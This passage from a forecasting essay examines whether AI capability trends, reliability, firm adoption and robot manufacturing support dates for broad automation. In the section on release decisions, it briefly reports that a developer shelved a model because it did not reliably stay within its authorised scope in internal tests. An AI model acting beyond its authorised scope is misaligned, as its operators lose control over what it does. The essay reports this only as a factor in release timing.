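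Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports such a test from April 2026. Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. For METR's horizons, it fitted every curve to the results up to January 2024 and compared the predictions with later results. It then repeated this, adding one result at a time, until it ran out of data. The main score was the average error over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch AI also checked whether removing a single result, or a short stretch of them, would change which curve ranked first.

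Epoch AI applied the test to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

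WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in recent training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

The two lines describe the past well, but a forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn the second one, because OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until that September. A forecast based on the single line would have been too pessimistic.

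Progress may have accelerated again since then. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate covers well-defined tasks and includes unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the finding but concedes that data from public models alone could also fit a single jump in otherwise steady progress. The published report lacks most of the evidence METR had found most useful, because Anthropic removed it, so outsiders cannot check the figure properly.

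### Work that a program cannot score

Nearly all of these measures use tasks that a program can check. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, so the scores may show models where they are strongest. For its November update, METR tested this by asking models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had earlier found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program runs tests on it.

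If real work trails the benchmarks by a constant factor, forecasters can allow for a predictable delay, but if it improves at a slower rate, the delay keeps growing. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) has an example of a constant factor. Horizons for tasks that involve clicking through websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, but they doubled about as fast. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or a delay of about two years at four months per doubling.

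In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap is growing, using data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80 percent success grew much more slowly than expected from extrapolating METR's chart. Four months at one company is too short to establish a growth rate, and staff may have given the models harder tasks over that time. Still, this is the right kind of evidence for premise 3, because the company needed the work done whether or not it made a good test.

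### How errors add up over many steps

A job with many steps needs a much higher success rate on each step than on the whole job. If the steps are independent and one failure ruins the job, the chance of success is the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps. For twenty steps at 99 percent each, that is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | Steps until overall success falls to about 50% |
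|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 6,931 |

A model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can complete jobs ten times as long at the same overall success rate. This may partly explain why time horizons can grow so fast. A model whose success rate per step rises from 99 to 99.9 percent has improved by less than one percentage point, but its 50 percent horizon is ten times as long.

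On this simple picture, the 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, but in practice the gap is wider. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that on METR's old task set, Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. One likely reason is that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which tasks the model can reliably do may therefore get far better results than its 50 percent horizon suggests.

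Buyers often need a success rate well above 80 percent. METR (2026) says some tasks are worth automating only at 98 percent or above, because a failure does a lot of damage or is hard to notice. Nobody has measured horizons at 99 percent. In the earlier example, where the 50 percent horizon is 10 hours, METR's curve would give a 99 percent horizon of about 3 minutes, while a constant failure rate per minute would give nearly 9. To find out which curve is right, METR would need about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98 percent, and its measured 99 percent horizon would be zero.

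The 50 and 80 percent horizons have followed similar trends, so METR reasonably expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same, but this hasn't been tested.

Catching and fixing errors can make work reliable sooner. If a programmer's automatic tests catch nine errors out of ten and the model then fixes them, a success rate of 99 percent per step effectively becomes 99.9 percent. This is easy in software because a program can undo a change, which a robot often cannot do.

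### Success rates for robots

The highest published figures for a general robot model come from the company Generalist, which compared its GEN-1 model with the older GEN-0 and a model without pre-training. GEN-1 used about an hour of robot data for each task.

| Task | No pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 | Repetitions in a row that the company shows for GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% | Over 200 |
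| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% | 200 |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% | 100 |

The company chose the tasks, ran these tests itself, and does not state how many attempts the percentages are based on. It shows GEN-1 folding T-shirts 86 times and packing blocks 1,800 times in a row, and acknowledges that other tasks it tried did not reach 99 percent.

Long runs without a failure are useful evidence of reliability, but weaker than they seem. A robot with a true success rate of 99 percent has a 13 percent chance of getting through 200 attempts without a failure, so a company that filmed eight such runs would expect to get about one flawless run to show. GEN-1's run of 1,800 in packing blocks is more convincing, because a robot with a 99 percent success rate would manage that only about once in 70 million tries. GEN-1 must therefore be considerably more reliable than 99 percent at that task.

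As a rule of thumb, showing with 95 percent confidence that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about three times that many attempts, or 30,000, without a failure. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so a single robot would need at least 100 hours. That is practical for boxes, but hardly for a chore that takes half an hour and needs someone to mess up the room again each time.

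Robots do worse in places they have not seen. Xiaomi's largest model reached 79 percent in the household tests described earlier, which the company also ran itself. Shared tests could make such figures comparable. In RoboArena, testers at several universities choose their own tasks and compare two policies without knowing which is which. RoboChallenge tests developers' policies on its own robots, and BEHAVIOR covers household activities in simulation. A ranking like RoboArena's shows which policy is better but not how often it fails, which a forecaster also needs to know.

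### Why factories need more than 99 percent

Factories repeat the same step so often that even rare failures become a daily problem. A robot that handles a part every 12 seconds for 16 hours a day handles 4,800 parts. If it succeeds 99 percent of the time, it fails 48 times a day, or once every 20 minutes, so someone has to stay close by. At 99.9 percent, it fails about five times a day, and at 99.99 percent, about once every two days.

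Failures also accumulate across stations. If a product passes through 50 stations and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, only 61 percent of products get through without a failure. At 99.99 percent per station, 99.5 percent do. The success rate required depends on how much disruption a failure causes. A rate of 99 percent may be enough for a warehouse that can send a misplaced parcel round again, but it may be too low for a line that stops whenever a part jams.

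Industrial robots have long been highly reliable at repeating programmed movements in tightly controlled settings. A learned policy has to match that reliability or do work that these robots can't. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much data a policy needs to become reliable as tasks require more precision. They used imitation learning to train a simulated robot arm to put a square peg in a hole, stack two slender blocks and roll a ball to a target, and varied the room for error in each task.

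For every task, failures fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations, as in the scaling studies above. But the exponent was smaller for finer tasks.

| Peg task: room between peg and hole | Exponent | Data needed to halve failures | Data needed to cut failures tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 2.6 times | 24 times |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 3.3 times | 53 times |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 7 times | 720 times |
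| 4 mm | 0.19 | 38 times | about 180,000 times |

Raising the success rate from 99 to 99.9 percent cuts failures tenfold. A company could achieve that for the loosest peg with a few years of growth in its data, but no realistic growth rate would be enough for the tightest.

Xu and colleagues summarise this in a second formula, log(N) = m / (P − c) + n, where N is the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate, P is the room for error, and m and n are fitted constants. As P approaches the limit c, N grows faster than exponentially. For the peg, c was 2.35 mm, so by this formula no number of demonstrations would teach the system to insert a peg with 1 mm of room.

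The limit depends on the whole system, and engineers can change it. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised c to 3.85 mm. Training on demonstrations that inserted the peg directly, without small corrections at the entrance, lowered it to 1.27 mm. However, the program that produced these demonstrations failed about half the time, and the team had to discard the failed attempts. Reducing the variety of objects and positions lowered c to 1.00 mm, which is often practical in a factory but not for a robot that works in people's homes.

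The exact numbers deserve little weight. The team ran every experiment in simulation, did only one training run for each combination of precision and data, and extrapolated some of the required amounts. The tests also covered only imitation learning, while GEN-1 used reinforcement learning as well. The pattern is still useful for forecasting. Forecasts for fine assembly will be too early if they use a growth rate measured on tasks that need little precision, such as putting a cup on a shelf. A better camera may bring fine assembly forward more than another million demonstrations would.

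### Whether robots have a trend to extend

In its 2025 comparison, METR estimated a time horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance software from the distance it covers before the driver has to take over. METR converted distances to times by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. It then multiplied the average time between interventions by ln(2), or about 0.69, because a system with a constant failure rate has a 50 percent chance of failing within that fraction of its average time between failures. An average of 100 minutes would thus give a horizon of 69 minutes. Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months for software, mathematics and science questions.

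The trend is real but narrow. The data comes from surveys and tracking apps, and owners may switch the driving system on mainly where they expect it to work. Waymo is probably far ahead, but METR could not include it because the company doesn't publish the necessary data. Progress in driving is also weak evidence of progress in handling objects.

For robots that handle objects, there is almost no trend to extrapolate. METR included RLBench, a set of simulated robot tasks, in its comparison but reported no doubling time for it. METR also estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, but one value for one chore doesn't show a trend.

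Failure rates from two Generalist models are not enough to establish a trend. On the three tasks in the table, the average failure rate fell from 36 to 1 percent in the five months between GEN-0 and GEN-1. Another 36-fold drop in the next five months would have meant about one failure in 3,600 attempts by September 2026. The company's August report on GEN-1.5 tested how well the model learns other tasks from very little data, so it doesn't show whether failures on these three kept falling at that rate.

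For a usable series, an evaluator who doesn't sell robots would have to test several generations of models on the same tasks, in places new to each robot, with enough attempts to distinguish 99 from 99.9 percent reliability. The scaling studies have measured how performance improves with more data, but none has followed robots' reliability over several years. Until one does, forecasters have no measured rate to put in the formula, so any date they give for reliable general-purpose robots depends on their judgement of how quickly failures will become rare.

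## How far language models are in use

Premise 4, that reliable work leads to deployment at a predictable pace, is easier to test on language models than on robots because people and firms have been adopting language models since late 2022. In surveys, the share of American businesses that use AI ranges from a quarter to more than four fifths, depending on who answers and what counts as use.

### The S-shaped adoption curve

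A new technology usually spreads slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as it runs out of likely users. Forecasters often describe this with the logistic curve:

share in use = L / (1 + e^(−k × (t − m)))

Here t is the time in years and L is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. The share reaches half of L at time m, and k determines how fast it rises. The relative growth rate is k × (1 − share / L). It starts close to k, so early adoption looks exponential, but it falls to half of k when the share reaches half of L.

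Early figures are of very little use for estimating the ceiling, L. While the share is small, the formula is roughly L × e^(k × (t − m)), so a low ceiling with an early midpoint gives almost the same numbers as a high ceiling with a late one. The table shows two hypothetical technologies, each used by 1 percent of firms at the start, whose shares nearly double each year at first.

| Year | Share of firms, ceiling of 30% | Share of firms, ceiling of 90% |
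|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 15.7% | 23.8% |
| 7 | 24.5% | 53.1% |
| 10 | 29.2% | 82.8% |

A survey with a margin of error of one percentage point could not distinguish the two adoption curves during the first three years. By year 7, one curve has passed half of all firms, which the other never does. To choose between them, a forecaster has to estimate how many firms have work that the technology can do and a reason to pay for it.

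A slowdown is not reliable evidence of a ceiling either. OpenAI announced 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, growth of about threefold a year. The service then took about ten months to reach a billion, a rate of only 1.3 times a year, which a forecaster could easily have mistaken for a ceiling. Growth picked up again, and by December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one in seven people. It has met the yardstick for reach since August.

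### The share of firms that use AI

Language models count as deeply in use here if more than half of all firms use them. The closest regular measure is a US Census Bureau survey that goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks and asks about AI of any kind. The Bureau has changed its question twice (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The oldest figures below come from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), and the others from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which republishes the Bureau's data.

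| What the question asks about | Period | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services | September 2023 to late 2025 | 3.7% to about 10% |
| AI in any business function | November 2025 to early October 2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% |
| "Super Intelligence" (formerly AI) in any business function | Mid-October to 1 November 2026 | 24.2% to 25.0% |

In November 2025, the survey question was reworded to include uses such as marketing and administration. St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump in reported AI use from about 10 to 17 percent to this change. A forecaster who joined the two series would mistake the change in wording for years of growth in a single month. The survey also adopted the term "Super Intelligence", which came from a presidential order. The share answering yes barely moved, but "do not know" answers rose from 9.6 to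 13.9 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise.

Only the middle series is both recent and long enough to extrapolate. A forecaster who chooses a ceiling can fit a logistic curve to the series' first and last values. With a ceiling of 100 percent, adoption passes half of all firms around the end of 2028. With a ceiling of 60 percent, it passes half about a year later, and with 40 percent, it never does. Yet in late April, halfway through the series, the three curves differ by only 0.3 percentage points, and the survey's estimate often changes by more than that from one fortnight to the next, so the forecaster cannot tell from the data which curve is right.

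Over short periods, firms' own plans have predicted their use of AI well. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that around 9 percent of firms in early 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and actual use matched this by the end of June. Bonney and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, give an expected rate of 22 percent within six months of the winter of 2025–26, and the survey recorded 21.7 percent in late June. For the longer term, Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026) reports projections by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that about 45 percent of firms there would use AI by 2030, up from 20 percent in 2025. That would still fall short of the yardstick, though the share among large firms would be above 80 percent.

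In the United States, too, large firms are more likely to use AI than very small ones. Willison found that in October 2026, AI use averaged 40.7 percent among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3 percent among those with one to four. Because there are so many tiny firms, they dominate the overall share when every firm counts equally. When Bonney and colleagues weighted firms by employment instead, the share using AI was 32 percent rather than 18 percent.

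Other sources report that more than half of businesses use AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half paid for AI in September 2026, but the figure appears to cover customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms use AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) gives a figure of 86 percent for small businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, but their owners may well be unusually keen on AI.

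But the Census figure is probably too low. European surveys list specific AI technologies, which helps firms recognise what they use. St. Louis Fed economists used the European pattern to estimate that 34 percent of American firms used AI in early 2025, about twice the share found by the reworded Census question that November. If the Census still misses half of all users, true adoption is now about 50 percent. The official count falls short of the yardstick for depth, but a count based on a broader definition of use might just meet it.

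### Agents, spending and measured effects

Most of this use is light. Among the Goldman Sachs alumni who use AI, only 18 percent have fully integrated it into their core operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 73 percent use free tools or spend less than 100 dollars a month, and only 18 percent use agents.

Larger companies have gone further with agents. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026) reports on a McKinsey survey. Among companies with revenue of at least a billion dollars, the share scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year. Among smaller ones, it stayed at 22 percent. The surveyed companies are hardly typical, since 22 percent is nearly as high as the Census figure for any use of AI. Scaling agents in one function can also leave most of a company's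 work unchanged.

Spending is even more uneven. In Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, while the median among the top 1 percent of spenders was about $10,200. That top 1 percent provided 80 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

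Effects on whole companies are still hard to find. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents reported that AI had made them personally more productive, but the share that saw any contribution to their company's operating earnings had barely changed from a year earlier. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. Tabarrok cites the Census survey, in which 95.7 percent of firms reported no change in employment due to AI.

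Light use may explain much of this. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If AI made those hours 30 percent more productive, a plausible figure invented for illustration, the gain over a 40-hour week would be about 1 percent, which a company could easily overlook. The executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

Acknowledged use in research has risen much faster. Epoch AI found that 25 percent of mathematics preprints (papers published before peer review) acknowledged AI in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April. If that growth had continued exponentially, the share would have passed 100 percent in November. Only 6 percent credited AI with a substantial contribution. In biology, 17 percent of preprints acknowledged a language model.

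Some of the rise may come from authors becoming more willing to admit using AI. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) describes a study in which only one in 40 papers suspected of AI writing disclosed it. In *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), Brand counted the figures, tables and theorems in papers and found that papers had not become richer in results by June. His count predates most of the jump in mathematics.

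### More code, but fewer extra releases

Software is the best place to study the lag between capability and output, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools range from autocomplete to agents that work without supervision, and the table shows the combined effect of adopting them all.

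| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues say the effect shrinks because people still have to review the code, combine it with other changes and decide when to release it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25.

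A simplified version of their model shows what such a low value means. Suppose code C and human review H matter equally and both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

output = (½ × C^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

In this example, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and ten times as much code raises it by 26 percent. Even an unlimited amount would add almost nothing more. Doubling both code and review doubles output. Better code-writing models would soon stop helping here, while a model that could take over reviewing might raise output abruptly. Because the lag between capability and output varies, a forecaster cannot predict output by adding a fixed number of months to a benchmark trend.

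Users may be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues studied four online marketplaces and found more new applications in most of them, but total use of new applications in their first three months had not risen in any. Either many of the new applications are poor, or people need time to find the good ones. The study omits software that companies write for themselves, where gains could be larger. Its comparison is also observational, although the matching makes it more credible.

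### Slow organisations and fast consumers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that such lags should be expected. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Companies have to change how they divide work, train staff and assign responsibility, and better models do little to speed this up. They give the example of electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, when they rearranged their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect safety rules to slow adoption wherever mistakes are dangerous.

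Language models have already spread much faster than electricity did. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years, and Anthropic's revenue grew about 14-fold in one year. Users already had the phones and computers they needed, and employees could start without waiting for their employer to reorganise. A sufficiently capable agent might also fit into an existing organisation much as a new employee does.

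Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated part of this reply. They cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Ramp's figures also weaken the argument from revenue, since much of the money comes from a few firms, largely in technology and finance. Software teams already had automatic tests and a routine for reviewing changes, so they needed less reorganisation than most. The evidence so far favours Narayanan and Kapoor on firms, though they give no rate from which to calculate a date. Adoption can speed up once a use is established. Customer service's share of the spending Ramp could classify rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October.

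### Release is a decision

Customers can adopt a model only if its developer releases it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had planned to release it to the public in October 2026. No trend in compute, benchmark scores or demand would have predicted the decision to shelve it.

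Holding back a model also distorts the trends. A chart of public models shows a pause even though the developer has a better model in its laboratory. If time horizons double every four months, a six-month delay is 1.5 doublings, so by the time the model is released, the developer's newest internal model may have a horizon 2.8 times as long. Developers may hold models back more often as capabilities grow, because more capable models can do more damage. A competitor could shorten the delay for customers by releasing a similar model, so the date when customers get that capability depends on several companies' decisions.

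## How fast robots can be built and put to work

Unlike software, robots have to be manufactured, so premise 4 depends on how fast companies can make them, what they cost and what buyers do with them.

### Robots built in 2025

Denain and Rivière's production study for Epoch AI covers five types of robot. The last column of the table below extends each trend by six years at the stated doubling time.

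| Type | Built in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Output in 2031 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 65 million |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 12 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 0.9 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 73 million |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 108 million |

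For humanoids, 12 doublings would multiply output by 4,096, to 65 million a year, which is more than two thirds of the world's car production. If output doubled only once a year, six doublings would multiply it by 64, to about 1 million. Getting the doubling time wrong by a factor of two therefore makes the forecast for 2031 wrong by a factor of 64.

Denain and Rivière project 75 million humanoids in 2031, close to the table's figure. Their projection of 593 million wheeled robots is inconsistent with a 42-month doubling time, so the table's figure is the safer extrapolation of that trend.

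Humanoid robot production has grown unusually fast because it started from a small base and many sales were for research and publicity. Both reasons suggest that growth will slow. A company can go from making 500 robots a year to 1,000 in the same building, but going from 500,000 to a million takes new factories and suppliers. Once most laboratories and events companies have a few robots, growth has to come from customers who want robots to do work. Still, Denain and Rivière give the trend some weight. Makers have hardly begun to automate their production lines, because demand has not yet required it, and doing so could keep growth high.

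They consider quadrupeds a better guide, since customers buy them for inspection and security. Chinese makers sell them for as little as $1,600, over 90 percent less than the American maker Boston Dynamics charges. If humanoid output doubled every 10 months, as quadruped output does, it would reach about 2.4 million robots in 2031.

Growth has slowed only a little so far. The market-research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026. It counted over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. That is 3.4 times the 2025 figure in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* and implies a doubling time of just under seven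 months.

### What a sudden rise in demand could do

If robots became able to do most manual work, demand for them would jump, and past production trends would no longer apply. To estimate how fast output could then grow, Denain and Rivière studied cases where wars suddenly raised demand for other complicated products. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year.

| Product | Before | After | Ratio |
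|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière treat a ratio of 1.4 to 2.2 as the most comparable range. In their scenario, demand jumps at the end of 2027, when humanoid output is 200,000 a year and its growth has slowed to a doubling every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 or 2.2 gives growth of 3.5 or 5.5 times a year. After three years at those rates, output would reach about 9 or 34 million humanoids a year, which they round to 10 to 30 million.

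The upper end looks too high. It needs growth of 5.5 times a year for three years, and nothing in the table grew that fast, even though governments at war could order car factories to make tanks. Robot makers would instead have to outbid other users for factories. But a machine that could replace a large share of manual labour might attract more money than any product in the table did.

### Factories and parts

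Denain and Rivière also directly estimate how fast robot factories could be built. Tesla's Shanghai car factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. They think a robot factory would take 6 to 9 months to build in China with unlimited money, and at least two years in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant could take only 6 to 10 months.

Denain and Rivière base their estimate of the space required on RoboFab, the factory of the humanoid maker Agility. It covers 70,000 square feet, makes 150 to 500 robots a year and has a target of 10,000. They assume that it reaches 60 percent of the target, or about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, which is close to the figure of about 0.1 cars per square foot for car factories. At that density, 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, built by about 40,000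 workers and run by 40,000 to 120,000. RoboFab would have to raise its output 12- to 40-fold to reach the assumed rate, so this is an estimate of what a mature factory might do.

Most parts for humanoid robots are plentiful. Manufacturers make 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1 percent of them. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. The low- to mid-priced humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 robots a year. It also needs four cycloidal reducers, and the 2 million made each year are enough for the same number of robots. The supply of torque sensors and precise joint encoders is enough for 1.25 million robots.

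These ceilings assume that every reducer in the world goes into a humanoid, so the practical limit is lower. Even the theoretical limit is near, since output that doubled every seven months from 54,000 a year would reach 500,000 in less than two years. More elaborate hands would lower the limit further, though most warehouse work doesn't need them. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators (powered joints) per hand, and Denain and Rivière think that designs like it could triple the number of reducers per robot, or more.

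Reducer makers can expand, since reducers don't require clean rooms or the accuracy of chipmaking. Denain and Rivière expect supply to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a jump in demand. If demand does jump, they think supply could rise 10- to 30-fold. They combine these limits into ranges for yearly output at the end of 2030, again assuming that demand jumps at the end of 2027.

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Near or beyond the limit |
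|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid ranges are lower than those from the wartime comparison because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, but even the lowest range exceeds the yardstick of a million robots a year. Once robots are good enough, manufacturing would therefore delay large-scale deployment by perhaps two or three years, but probably not by decades. The study gives no reason to expect the jump in 2027. If it came in 2030, the same build-up would start from a larger base of suppliers and run until about 2033.

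### How costs fall as production grows

Products usually get cheaper as their makers gain experience. The experience curve describes this with a constant percentage: each time cumulative production doubles, the cost of a unit falls by the same share. After n doublings,

cost = starting cost × (1 − r)^n

where r is the fall per doubling. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, a 2025 post on the website of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, starts from a humanoid that costs $100,000 at an output of about 10,000 a year. He uses an r of 20 percent, the figure for solar panels, and applies it to yearly output. When output grows at a steady exponential rate, cumulative production eventually grows at the same rate, so the two versions give similar results. A thousandfold rise is ten doublings and brings the cost down to about $10,000.

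Todd notes that estimates of r for other industries run from 5 to 40 percent. That range matters a great deal over ten doublings.

| Fall in cost per doubling | Cost after ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 5% | $60,000 |
| 10% | $35,000 |
| 20% | $10,700 |
| 40% | $600 |

Nobody has reliable long-run data for humanoids. CGTN (2026) cites a count by the research firm IDC of about 18,000 humanoids and $440 million in revenue for 2025, or about $24,000 each. That is a quarter of Todd's starting price, partly because many of these robots are small models for research and shows. For 2026, the firm Smart Analytics Global expects nearly 60,000 humanoids and $1.6 billion, or about $27,000 each, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI’s house of disorder* (2026). If prices had followed a 20 percent curve, the average would have fallen by about a third. Prices so far do not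 confirm the curve, but the comparison is too weak to refute it, since the two firms count differently and buyers may have moved to larger models.

Some of a robot's parts are already made in such large numbers that building more robots will do little to lower their cost. Camera makers, for example, produce billions of cameras a year, so robots are unlikely to double the total ever made. If such parts made up half the cost of a $100,000 robot (an invented share), ten doublings of robot production, each cutting costs by 20 percent, would reduce only the other half, and the robot would still cost about $55,000.

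Todd converts his prices into an hourly cost. A $10,000 robot that works day and night for three years costs about 40 cents an hour, and maintenance roughly doubles that. Electricity adds 3 cents. Running the AI model might cost up to $10 an hour at first, but if efficiency tripled every year, it would cost between one and two cents after six years. The total would then be under a dollar an hour. The hourly cost depends heavily on how much the robot is used. A household robot used for two hours a day would cost about $4.60 an hour before maintenance, and the household would also have to pay the wage of any remote worker needed to operate it.

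### Todd's billion robots a year

Todd thinks that at such prices demand could quickly reach a billion robots a year, and that converted car plants might supply them in under five years. He estimates the plants' capacity by weight. The world builds 90 million cars a year at about 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. At 80 kilograms per robot, that equals 1.7 billion robots a year. He assumes that half of this capacity survives the conversion, which leaves about 0.8 billion.

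Weight is a doubtful measure of what a factory can make, since a watch weighs far less than a saucepan but takes more work. Denain and Rivière use floor space instead, and estimate that a factory makes 0.09 humanoids or 0.1 cars per square foot a year. At that rate, all the world's car factories could make about 81 million humanoids a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. 1X (2026), a maker of home robots, gives a capacity of 10,000 a year for its factory in Hayward, California, which covers 58,000 square feet and makes its own motors. At that density, car factories could make about 155 million. Both humanoid densities come from company plans, but both put the total well below Todd's figure.

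Parts are a larger obstacle. A billion humanoids of the kind in Epoch AI's study would need 2,000 times the present supply of planetary reducers, and Denain and Rivière think even a 30-fold rise by 2030 would be ambitious. Todd warned that some component might become the bottleneck and asked readers who knew manufacturing to comment. He also calculated that reaching a billion robots would take 17 years if companies could not use car plants and output doubled every year from 10,000. His five-year figure is best read as a rough upper limit on speed, because it assumes that robots can already replace human workers and that the whole car industry stops making cars.

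### Robots that build robots

Todd expects robots to speed up their own production eventually, as do Denain and Rivière, though Denain and Rivière leave this out of their ranges. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by its own description, makes the fullest case for this effect. It argues that once robots can do all the physical work in an economy, they can build the factories, machines and parts that produce more robots. The number of robots then grows in proportion to the number that already exist, and the supply of human workers no longer limits it.

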